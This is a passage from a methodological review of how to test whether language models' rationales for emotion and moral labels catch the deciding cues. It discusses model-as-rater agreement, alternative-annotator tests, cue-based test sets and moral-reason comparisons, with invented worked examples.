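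The same study shows that explanations influence the people who read them. ChatGPT had failed to recognise 159 of 795 tweets as hateful. Crowdworkers judged these 159 on a scale from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful). Their average rating was −0.41 when they saw only the tweet, −0.52 with ChatGPT's explanation and 0.29 with the human explanation. Huang and colleagues warn that ChatGPT could mislead people when it is wrong. The human explanations shifted the ratings far more, but the crowdworkers already leaned towards ChatGPT's view, so it had less room to persuade them. Both effects are another reason for raters to interpret the text before they see any rationale.

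Model explanations can also be more specific than human ones. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which is about unusual outcomes of scenes in images, model explanations averaged 3.46 out of 5 for specificity and human ones 2.29, though the human explanations were more diverse. But a rationale can be specific about the wrong thing, as GPT-3.5 was about the masks.

Raters therefore need a question about whether the rationale includes the decisive detail. The rating guide in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has one, called "coverage". An explanation that gives a reason for the label, but not the main one, scores 3 to 5 out of 7, and one that misses the most critical points scores lower. This question would catch many shallow rationales if the raters know the main reason. In the mask example, they would have to notice the school.

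One solution is to ask the person who had the feeling. *CAREBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of appraisals, includes the writers' answers about their situations. For 100 scenarios, two evaluators compared these answers with explanations from six models and one human observer who had only read the story. The models' explanations were consistent with the writer's answer more often than the observer's were on all five appraisals. But when the evaluators picked the single best explanation, they chose the observer's more often than any one model's for questions about control and certainty.

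This is better evidence for models than the 2023 ratings, because the evaluators could check explanations against the writer's account. But vague explanations are rarely inconsistent with anything, which may partly explain why the models did so well on consistency. If the six models wrote similar explanations, they would have split the votes for best explanation, giving the one human observer an advantage. Comparing the observer with one model at a time would avoid this.

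### Models as raters

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers have models rate the rationales. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, then had four models rate the same explanations. When one of the three larger models replaced a randomly chosen person, agreement among the five raters mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

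The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the majority of human raters on whether an explanation showed the difference between the possible answers, but no model did better than 0.54 on whether it contained unnecessary information. Models were therefore weakest at detecting the kind of padding that helped GPT-3.5 in the mask example.

The high figure suggests asking whether a rationale for emotional text shows why the label is "anger" and not "disappointment". "The writer is upset with a friend" would fail, because it fits both. But ACORN contains many explanations that people had carefully written to contrast the answers, alongside others that don't try to, so the two kinds may have been unusually easy to tell apart.

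Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could fill in for a missing rater. Adding a model to two people raised their correlation with the five-person majority by 0.02, to 0.83, whereas three people reached 0.89. This comparison slightly favors the third person, whose votes are part of that majority. With three or more people, adding a model left the correlation almost unchanged or slightly lowered it. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

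Models may also favour model-written text. In a blind comparison in *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), five model judges chose a model's comments on whether a text was AI-generated over those of human experts 72.3% of the time. The model's comments were about a quarter longer (444 characters to 357). They may well have been better, but a bias towards length would have produced a similar result. Using several model judges doesn't solve this if they share the bias. In the study of product recommendations, model raters disagreed with one another much less than people did, which could reflect shared habits rather than accuracy.

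Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, examined what makes people prefer one rationale to another. They scored model answers to maths and logic questions on twelve attributes, using three models and their own judgement, and trained a classifier to predict which answers people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. They defined plausibility as whether a rationale seems believable "regardless of truth". Faithfulness was among the top five attributes in only one of eight analyses.

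Checking the steps of a maths rationale can help a reader catch one that is plausible but wrong, but there is no similar way to check whether a writer was hurt by a reply's lateness or its sarcasm. Plausibility could therefore influence ratings of emotional text even more, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

People also give different reasons from one another, so a model can't be expected to match all of them. A fairer question is whether its reasons are as close to the group's as another person's would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 texts. For reasons that coders have already sorted into categories, it works as follows:

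1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave a reason in the same category as this person, and what share gave one in the same category as the model.
2. Count how often the model's score is at least as high as the person's (ρ for the model), and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's (ρ for the person). A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's ρ is higher than the person's ρ minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
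4. Repeat this for each annotator, and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In this invented example, annotators A, B and C and a model each explain why five messages express anger, and the test leaves out A.

| Message | A | B | C | Model | A's score | Model's score | Closer to B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | irony | irony | irony | too general | 1 | 0 | A |
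| 2 | irony | broken promise | broken promise | broken promise | 0 | 1 | Model |
| 3 | broken promise | broken promise | irony | broken promise | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 4 | insult | insult | insult | insult | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 5 | irony | irony | too general | too general | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

The model and A each score at least as high as the other on four of the five messages, so ρ is 0.8 for both. They tie on message 5 only because the model's rationale was as vague as C's. To avoid rewarding vagueness, a project can count "too general" as matching nothing, and A would then score higher than the model on message 5.

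Now suppose the project applies that rule to 100 messages and sets ε at 0.15.

| Left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | ρ (model) | ρ (person) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| B | 15 | 17 | 68 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| C | 8 | 22 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The *p*-values come from a *t*-test:

*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *d* is the person's ρ minus the model's, *n* is the number of messages, and *s* is the standard deviation of the results, with a win for the person scored as 1, a win for the model as −1 and a tie as 0. For A, *d* is 0 and *s* is 0.55, so *t* is −0.15/0.055, or about −2.7. After the correction for multiple tests, the model wins against A and B but not against C, so it passes with two annotators out of three.

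The model passes even though it was never closer to the group than the left-out person was, because ε allows it to be slightly worse. The result also depends heavily on the codebook. Any model would pass if there were only one category, and even a very shallow model would pass if one broad category, such as "someone treated the writer badly", covered irony, insults and broken promises, because most messages would then be ties.

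Calderon and colleagues also allow similarity scores in place of categories, so the test can run on uncoded text. This brings back the problem of wording, since a rationale could score well by sharing stock phrases with the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried this version only on descriptions of abstract shapes, where one of the four models passed. On the other nine datasets, which have labels or ratings, six models from 2024 had widely varying results. In one dataset about emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten aspects. The aspects that models struggled with often required more emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

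Calderon and colleagues prove that, when annotations are categories, a model that gives the annotators' most common answer for each item gets the best possible score. Such a model would score at least as well as every annotator while leaving out every minority reason.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor that doesn't need the same annotators for every text. It repeatedly draws three human answers per text, replaces one with the model's, and compares the agreement before and after. With *R* as the agreement among people, the agreement with the model included must be reliably higher than

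*R* − 0.1 × (1 − *R*)

For example, if people agree at 0.60, the model may lower that to 0.56 but no further. In simulations where the old and new tests wrongly accepted worse models at the same rate, the new test more often accepted models that were more accurate than the human annotators.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to labels from 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoning step by step raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45 on moral judgements of real-life anecdotes, and from 0.20 to 0.22 on irony. On labels about loneliness, the same replacement lowered agreement from 0.90 to 0.57, and no model passed. Across all 20 datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 cases when each used its best prompt.

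A project can run this test on coded reasons if at least three people have explained each text. Omar and colleagues advise against using it where human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations random answers began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. They also offer a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. This version suits research on why people disagree, since a model that always gives the majority's reason would make the annotators look more unanimous than they are.

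Neither version can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. The annotator and GPT-3.5 both overlooked the school's role in the mask post, so such a test would count their reasons as a match.

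## Checking for missed emotional cues

People and models sometimes make the same mistake, such as overlooking the school in the mask post. A test can catch this only if someone has established beforehand which detail determines the correct interpretation. The test should also score texts that name an emotion separately from texts that only imply one, because an average over both can hide a large difference between them.

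*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports separate scores for apparent and hidden emotion. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.9 on apparent emotion and 57.6 on hidden emotion, Gemini scored 67.3 and 57.2, and Claude scored 67.0 and 48.2. In English, no model scored above 38.3 on hidden emotion.

In one workplace scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying how to improve it. The colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's emotion "grievance", but the answer key has "aversion/dissatisfaction". The models often misread restrained resistance as hurt, though these two labels are close enough that careful annotators might also disagree. A rationale would be more informative than the label here because it would show whether the model had noticed that the question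 is a challenge.

The gap looks even larger in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), which tests models that also process images and sound. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 78.4 on a task with explicit emotions but 19.3 on one about people's intentions. Because the tasks differ, the gap may have little to do with how openly people express themselves. A fairer test would use the same question and the same emotions, and vary only how the text conveys them.

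### Building a test set

The table gives invented examples of one text that names its emotion and four that imply it.

| Type | Text | Likely label | Deciding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | "I'm furious that you forgot my birthday" | Anger | The word "furious" |
| Sarcasm | "Thanks for remembering my birthday, only a week late" | Anger | The lateness makes the thanks ironic |
| Understatement | "Not my best week", written after a house fire | Sadness | The words are far too mild for the event |
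| Mixed feeling | "She got the job in Oslo! The flat will be very quiet" | Joy and sadness | The quiet flat means that she is leaving |
| Context | "Fine, do what you like", after a partner cancels a third trip | Anger | The two earlier cancellations |

Every text that implies an emotion needs a counterpart that changes only the cue. For example, "Thanks for remembering my birthday, and right on time" is probably sincere, and "Not my best week" is not an understatement if the writer has only lost an umbrella. Without counterparts, a model that treated all thanks as sarcastic would get a perfect score on the sarcastic examples.

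The test's author may find a cue more obvious than other people do, so at least five annotators should label each text and write down what decided their answer. No one should see both versions of a pair, since the difference would reveal the cue. If the majority label changes with the cue and most annotators who see the cue mention it, the pair can go into the main test. Pairs on which annotators split should go into a separate set of ambiguous texts. Deleting them would leave only the cues that people find easy, and counting the model's answers to them as errors would be unfair.

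It also helps to record whether the other words give no sign of the emotion or suggest a different one, because a model might handle one kind of text and fail on the other. "Not my best week" has no strong emotion word, while "thanks" in the birthday message suggests gratitude. With 100 texts of each kind, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the sample is large enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank similar models.

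### Scoring the deciding cue

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations against experts' criteria. One of its seven tasks is to label the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions. For each task, a model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature, and experts corrected it. The criteria for emotion include emotion words, humour markers, praise and how pleasant the feeling is.

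A model then scores each explanation in four steps. It splits the explanation into separate claims and rejects any that the text doesn't support or that don't help to explain the predicted label. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Finally, each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, rejected claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average over its *n* claims:

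score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the score of claim *i*.

On the emotion task, six models' explanations scored between 0.87 and 0.92 with a plain prompt, but only 27% to 41% of the models' labels were correct. GPT-5-mini had the most accurate labels and the lowest-scoring explanations. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relation between explanation scores and label accuracy on any of the seven tasks, and concluded that reasoning like an expert is a separate ability from getting the answer right.

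How the score works suggests a simpler explanation for emotional text. Suppose a model labels the late birthday message "joy" and makes three claims: the writer says thanks, the tone is positive, and birthdays are happy occasions. The first two might match the criteria completely and the third partly, for a score of 2.5/3 = 0.83. Each claim supports the label the model chose. Leaving out the lateness doesn't lower the score, because the formula measures only how much of the explanation's content is relevant.

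The psychology expert who reviewed the emotion scores found that the automatic scorer was reliable for emotion words, emojis and praise, but less reliable when emotion was "implied, ironic, or intertwined with multiple sentiments". The expert also found that it gave scores that were too high to claims about how pleasant or intense a feeling was.

A cue test can keep the three-point scale but replace the general criteria with the deciding cue for each text. The scorer should check whether the rationale mentions that cue and whether it draws the right conclusion from it.

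| Label | Rationale for the late birthday message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | The thanks are ironic because the greeting came a week late | 1 |
| Anger | The writer is being sarcastic | 0.5 |
| Anger | The writer is upset with a friend | 0 |
| Joy | The writer is grateful that the friend remembered, even a week late | 0 |

The last rationale mentions the lateness but misreads it, so searching for the word "late" would wrongly give it credit. Limiting rationales to a sentence or two keeps models from earning points by listing every detail. A model may be able to do the scoring if it has the answer key, because it only has to compare a rationale with a known cue rather than detect the irony on its own. Someone should still check a sample by hand.

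Evaluations should report label and cue results together. Suppose a model labels 75 of 100 sarcastic texts correctly, but its rationales give the deciding cue for only 55 of those. Label accuracy is 75%, but the rationales for 20 of the 75 correct labels (27%) would not help someone checking for sarcasm.

### Emotions marked by explicit words

Some emotions are much easier to label than others because people tend to express them with the same few words. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* for four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The models gave only labels, without writing rationales or reasoning before they answered.

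Each model labelled 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". It also rated 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a dataset that scores text on how pleasant and intense the reader's feelings are and how much in control the reader feels. Each model answered 40 times per text, for a total of 640,000 responses across all models. With these repeated answers, Inoshita and colleagues could compare the spread of a model's answers with that of the annotators' answers.

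They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With *p* for the annotators' distribution, *q* for the model's and *m* for the average of the two,

JSD = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If half the annotators choose "amusement" and half "annoyance", but the model always answers "annoyance", the divergence is 0.31. The four models' averages were worse than that, between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a small older model trained on GoEmotions, scored 0.30.

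These numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, only three to five people labelled each comment, so a second group of annotators would also diverge from the first, which puts the best achievable score well above 0. Second, Inoshita and colleagues drew their 2,000 comments from the whole dataset, including the part used to train RoBERTa, which may exaggerate RoBERTa's lead.

To measure how far explicit words mark an emotion, they combined two quantities into a "lexical transparency score". One is how close the emotion's name is in meaning to the texts that people gave that label, according to a language model. The other is the share of those texts that contain at least one word listed under the emotion in a standard dictionary of emotion words. Each is rescaled so that the lowest category gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and the score is their average:

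*T* = ½ (*similarity* + *coverage*)

For example, if coverage ranges from 10% to 70% across the categories, an emotion with 60% coverage has a rescaled coverage of (60 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 0.83. If its rescaled similarity is 0.9, its transparency is about 0.87.

Love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness were the most transparent categories, while neutral, realisation, approval, relief and disapproval were the least transparent. The next table shows the rank correlation between each model's answers and the annotators' across texts, where 1 would be a perfect match in order.

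| Emotion | Lowest of four models | Highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Love | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Remorse | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Annoyance | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Disappointment | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Embarrassment | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Realisation | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Approval | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Nervousness | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Transparency had a correlation of 0.51 with these results across the 28 categories, so it predicts them moderately well. The evidence for explicit words is weaker. Dictionary coverage, the half of the score that counts them, had a correlation of only 0.28 on its own, which could easily be chance. The dictionary may be too crude for 28 categories, since it sorts words under only eight emotions, which don't include gratitude or realisation.

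Inoshita and colleagues suggest using the score to decide in advance which emotions a model can safely label. But calculating it requires texts that people have already labelled, and a project that has those can measure agreement directly. The researchers also advise against using a model without human checks for any emotion where the correlation is below 0.3. The average correlation across the four models is below 0.3 for 17 of the 28 categories, including annoyance, disappointment and embarrassment.

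Three of the models also overused "disapproval", by 16 to 27 percentage points. Qwen3-8B had the best overall divergence, but mainly because it often answered "neutral".

Calibration helped a little. Isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to convert a model's rate for each emotion into the typical human rate, worked best for three of the models.

| Model | Divergence before | Divergence after isotonic regression |
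|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.471 |

The improvements of 12% to 14% still left these three models far behind RoBERTa, and Qwen3-8B got worse. This kind of correction adjusts how often a model chooses "anger" overall, so it can't recover a missed cue. If the model rates a mild complaint as angrier than the sarcastic birthday message, the correction won't reverse their order.

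### The writer's word and the model's word

Annotators' labels are guesses about a writer's feelings. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used the writers' own words instead. The study collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their emotion, in phrases such as "I feel guilty", then hid the emotion word and had models fill it in from the rest of the post. This is an easy way to get texts that imply an emotion the writer has confirmed, although other emotion words often remain in the post. It also misses posts whose writers never name their feelings, which probably include most sarcastic ones.

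The writers used 251 different emotion words, and GPT-4o gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when it first saw four similar posts with their answers. Step-by-step prompting lowered most models' scores and made no real difference to GPT-4o's. Many errors were near misses that lost some detail. The best models often wrote "angry" for "furious", "afraid" for "terrified" and "frustrated" for "disheartened", and they overused "anxious" and "overwhelmed".

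Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer had clearly differed. Three experts with doctorates in psychology or related fields chose the better word without knowing whose it was. By majority vote, they chose the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They considered both equally good for 5 and reached no majority on 22. (The paper gives 43.7% for the model and 40.0% for the writer, but the counts come to 45.5% and 41.8%.) A difference of eight posts could easily be chance, so the experts showed no clear preference.

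They also seldom agreed with one another. All three made the same choice for only 36% of the posts (kappa = 0.21). In one post, a writer's sister had survived an ectopic pregnancy, and the writer was angry that new abortion laws could have prevented her treatment. The sentence to complete was "I am [blank] but also livid". GPT-4o wrote "relieved", which fits both the good outcome and the word "but". The writer had written "sad", which even a careful reader might not choose.

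The experts' reasons for their choices are more revealing than the totals.

| Reason for the choice | Writer's word chosen | Model's word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Fits other words that describe the experience | 101 | 58 |
| Has the right degree of specificity | 39 | 69 |
| Fits a published definition of the emotion | 25 | 57 |
| Has the right intensity | 20 | 37 |

When the experts preferred the writer's word, the most common reason was that it fitted the context. Specificity and a match with the textbook definition were more often reasons for preferring the model's word. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o missed contextual cues, because its answers didn't include reasons and it may have picked up the same details but given them less weight. The sample also excludes every post where the model's word was equivalent to the writer's, so it can't show how often GPT-4o misses cues overall.

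### When human and model judges give reasons

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, provides the strongest evidence that models notice much the same things as people. It has 300 unfinished conversations between someone in distress and a supporter. Sixteen models each wrote the supporter's next message, and so did three people per conversation, from a pool of 12. Judges then compared replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

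For each pair, five people chose the reply that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically, and explained their choice in their own words. GPT, Claude and Gemini models also judged the pairs, using a rubric with five dimensions. One of these, "attunement", is whether a reply picks up the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation instead of offering generic reassurance.

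Over 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. The methods section defines the models' agreement as a match between the majority of models and the majority of people. If the 79.5% compares individuals, the comparison may slightly favor the models, because majority judgments vary less than individual ones.

*HEART* also compared the reasons that people and models wrote for their choices, sorting them into shared themes, such as "names the feeling" or "offers a doable next step", and adjusting for length. When people and models chose the same reply, their reasons matched on these themes in 68% of cases.

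According to the main text, only the models saw the rubric, but one figure caption describes the human judges as using it too. If the judges didn't see it, the 68% match is more impressive, because they arrived at similar considerations unprompted. But the models had been told what to look for, and might have overlooked some of those considerations without the rubric. Similarly, models find irony more easily when they have an answer key.

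More seriously, the 68% figure counts a theme as matching when neither side mentions it. Suppose each theme appears in 20% of people's reasons and 20% of models' reasons. Two unrelated sets of reasons would then match on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of themes. The true frequencies may differ, but without them or a chance-corrected score, it's unclear how much of the match exceeds chance. The figure also leaves out comparisons where people and models chose different replies, and their reasons would probably differ most in those cases.

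On emotionally ambiguous comparisons, where the five people had no clear consensus and the models' scores were mixed, agreement between people and models fell to 61.3%. When five people split three to two, only 60% of them are in the majority, so the models predicted the majority about as well as one of the five people would have.

The direction of the errors does seem specific to the models. When they disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that could have fitted any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." This is equivalent to preferring a shallow rationale. The model judges also agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more than people did, so they may share this bias.

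People preferred a model's reply to a human one in 46.8% of comparisons and the human one in 35.8%, with the rest tied. But the models relied heavily on a few strategies, mainly reassurance and encouragement, while the human supporters varied theirs more. In 20 conversations that the researchers had made more hostile, the human supporters were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to keep reassuring. Agreement between human and model judges was only slightly lower in these conversations, at 76%.

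HEART is important evidence to weigh against the label studies because it compares reasons as well as answers. However, its judges explained why they preferred a reply. A judge can notice that a reply names the feeling without having worked out why the person in distress feels that way. To test for missed cues, a study would also need to ask judges about that person's last message before showing them any replies.

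### Shared difficulty and errors specific to models

A model may do badly on an emotion because the emotion is hard for anyone to identify, or because of how the model represents it. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, investigated the second possibility in seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They identified the features that drive each of six emotion labels by switching features off and seeing which answers changed.

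Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust depended on many weak ones that were often active at the same time as those for anger. When the researchers copied the disgust features from one text into another, the model's answer often changed to "anger" instead of "disgust". Surprise overlapped with joy in a similar way. The models also labelled disgust and surprise worst, with average F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.32, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness.

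The researchers then used labelled examples to learn how much to strengthen or weaken each of about 250 features per model. The score for disgust rose to 0.68 and for surprise to 0.47. This means the models already contained useful information about disgust that they hadn't been using, which suggests a problem with the models and not just with the texts. Some of the gain may come from learning when texts in these datasets are labelled "disgust" rather than "anger", since the average score over all six emotions rose by 0.10 on the original data but only by about 0.05 on two other datasets.

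The researchers also removed every text containing words closely associated with one label and balanced the remaining labels. The unadjusted models scored an average of 0.54 on the texts that were left, compared with 0.60 on the full set. This small drop is some evidence against the idea that models only match emotion words. But the researchers point out that someone who reports disgust may also be angry, and that people confuse the two as well. Their experiments can't fully separate a model's bias from a real overlap between the emotions.

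*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) found a difference between people and models that is harder to attribute to the texts. It asked 72 people and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to imagine themselves in everyday situations that evoke a stated emotion and rate each situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The models' ratings varied less than people's across situations with the same emotion, and differed more between emotions. A classifier could identify the emotion from the ratings alone with an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80 for the models but only 0.26 for people.

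Human ratings are noisier because each situation's average comes from about four people, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for this. Different models also resembled one another more than different groups of people did, and the newest models were among the most uniform. The study didn't test rationales, but it suggests one way they could become shallow. A model with a single typical picture of guilt will tend to explain every guilty message with the typical reason, even if the writer feels guilty about something unusual.

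These studies suggest that low scores on fine-grained emotion labels largely reflect a difficulty that people share. Experts barely agreed on whether a model's word or the writer's was better, and people disagreed with each other about the same supportive replies on which they disagreed with the models. The models' errors consistently lean towards the common word, the typical case and the warm but general reply, which is a clearer sign of a problem specific to models.

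A project can estimate how much of the model's drop on sarcastic texts reflects difficulty that people share by giving the cue test to annotators who didn't help build it. Suppose the annotators mention the deciding cue in 90% of texts that name an emotion and 70% of sarcastic ones, while the model mentions it in 90% and 50%. The annotators' rate falls by 20 points and the model's by 40, so about half of the model's drop is shared difficulty. The project can then compare which texts each of them missed. If the model mostly fails on texts that people understand, one human reader can correct it, but if both miss the same cues, the project needs the writer or someone who knows the context.

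## Checking for missed moral cues

A model may agree with people that an act is wrong and still give a reason that none of them had in mind. Researchers can detect this by having people and models choose their reasons from the same list. Recent studies use two such lists, one from psychology and one from philosophy.

### Moral foundations and basic duties

Moral foundations theory, the psychological scheme, sorts moral concerns into five domains, each with a virtue and a vice.

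| Foundation | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting or nurturing others | Cruelty, or indifference to suffering |
| Fairness/cheating | Equity, rights and following rules | Exploitation, dishonesty or manipulation |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Solidarity with one's group | Abandoning one's group |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for leaders and traditions | Disrespect, disobedience or rebellion |
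| Purity/degradation | Cleanliness, modesty or moral elevation | Defilement, obscenity or corruption |

A revised version of moral foundations theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations. For *MFTCXplain*, annotators treated each virtue and vice as a separate category, because someone who condemns harm isn't necessarily expressing care.

The philosophical list goes back to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties and that none of them always outweighs the rest. Machidon and colleagues adapted ten duties from Robert Audi's later version: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making up for past wrongs, helping others, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect.

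The list of moral categories affects which missed cues a project can find. Moral foundations theory has no category for promises, so annotators might put a friend's broken promise under cheating, betrayal or harm. The list of duties has a category for promises but none for group loyalty, obedience or purity. A project that studies broken trust would do better with the list of duties, perhaps with a category for disloyalty added.

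### Comparing the spread of reasons

To compare a model with people, Machidon and colleagues calculate what share of all the reasons given falls under each ground *r*:

*P*(*r*) = mentions of *r* / mentions of all grounds

They then average the differences between the model's shares and people's over all *R* grounds:

deviation = (1/*R*) Σᵣ |*P*_model(*r*) − *P*_people(*r*)|

Suppose people's reasons are 40% harm, 35% broken promises and 25% disrespect, while the model's are 40%, 10% and 50%. The differences are 0, 25 and 25 percentage points, so the deviation, which is their average, is about 17 points.

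Deviation can be low even when the model gives the wrong reason for each text. If people cite a broken promise for one text and harm for another, and the model does the reverse, the deviation is zero. Deviation can also be high when the model has missed nothing. If a person marks only the broken promise in each text, while the model marks the broken promise, harm and disrespect, promises fall from 100% to 33% of the grounds marked, although the model noticed every broken promise. A project looking for missed cues should therefore also count how often the model mentions a ground when most annotators did.

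### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues took 500 short English items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgement tasks. A fifth of the items were about everyday wrongs, a fifth about excuses for not doing a duty, and a fifth about what someone deserves. For these items, annotators and models chose their reasons from fixed lists. The remaining items, about welfare and character, had free-text reasons, which the study did not compare. Three people from a pool of five with broadly Central European backgrounds judged each item.

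Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, which is close to human performance on labels but perhaps slightly below it. The 88% agreement among people is not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. With three annotators and two possible labels, 88% agreement between pairs implies that each person matched the majority about 94% of the time, though that figure is helped by each person's own vote counting toward the majority.

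The annotators and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse. They then had to classify it as irrelevant to the duty, impossible to fulfil, morally right or morally wrong. Two of the three annotators chose "irrelevant", since a driver owes the toll whoever owns the car, while every model chose "morally wrong".

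The theft is wrong, but it isn't why the excuse fails. A model that rejects the excuse because of the theft might accept an equally poor one that involves no crime, such as "No, because this is my brother's car". A similar item suggests that this can happen. In it, someone who is asked about walking the dog soon refuses because they walked him yesterday. All the annotators rejected this excuse as irrelevant, but one of the smaller open models accepted it.

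Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and the open models 55.8%. Machidon and colleagues conclude that models respond to whatever is morally striking in the situation and do not adequately account for how the excuse relates to the duty.

Another possible explanation is that some models used "morally wrong" to mean that neglecting the duty for the reason given would be wrong, which is compatible with the excuse being irrelevant. Several models also chose this category for the dog item, although that excuse contains nothing shocking. People found the categories hard to apply too, and two people chose the same one only 63% of the time. Clearer definitions, with an example of an irrelevant but harmless excuse, might reduce the difference.

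Models and people also cited different duties. For everyday wrongs, disrespect made up 25.7% of the leading models' reasons and 18.4% of people's, while people more often cited broken promises and untruthfulness. Harm was the most common reason for both. In the items about excuses, people cited promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%, while models cited it far less and relied more on harm, respect and justice.

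This is the most direct evidence that models overlook broken trust, but the figures for excuses should be interpreted cautiously. Annotators could name a principle for these items only if they had judged the case to be a moral matter. Someone who marked the toll-booth excuse "irrelevant" would have named none, while a model that marked it "morally wrong" could add justice or harm because of the theft. The models' shares therefore probably include many cases for which people named no principle. The shift in everyday wrongs doesn't have this problem, though it could partly reflect models choosing more principles per item.

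For claims about what people deserve, the annotators and models sometimes differed even in their verdicts. In one example, a seller felt entitled to good word of mouth after supplying a customer with a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not. The annotators apparently saw good word of mouth as a normal return for good service, while the models seemed to apply a stricter standard for entitlement.

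### How much overlap to expect

The table shows how much people's reasons overlapped with each other's and with models'. Annotators could pick several duties, so the duty rows use Jaccard overlap. The other rows show how often two annotators made the same choice.

| Reasons compared | People with people | People with models | Leading models with each other | Open models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
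| Duties, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Duties, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Desert | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

In every row, models overlap with people 83% to 89% as much as people overlap with each other, so a second person would not do much better than a model. Reporting only the 0.350 for everyday wrongs, without the overlap between people, would make the models look much worse than they are. The second column also pools the leading models with weaker open ones, so the best models may come closer. With 100 items of each kind, the small difference for excuses could easily be chance.

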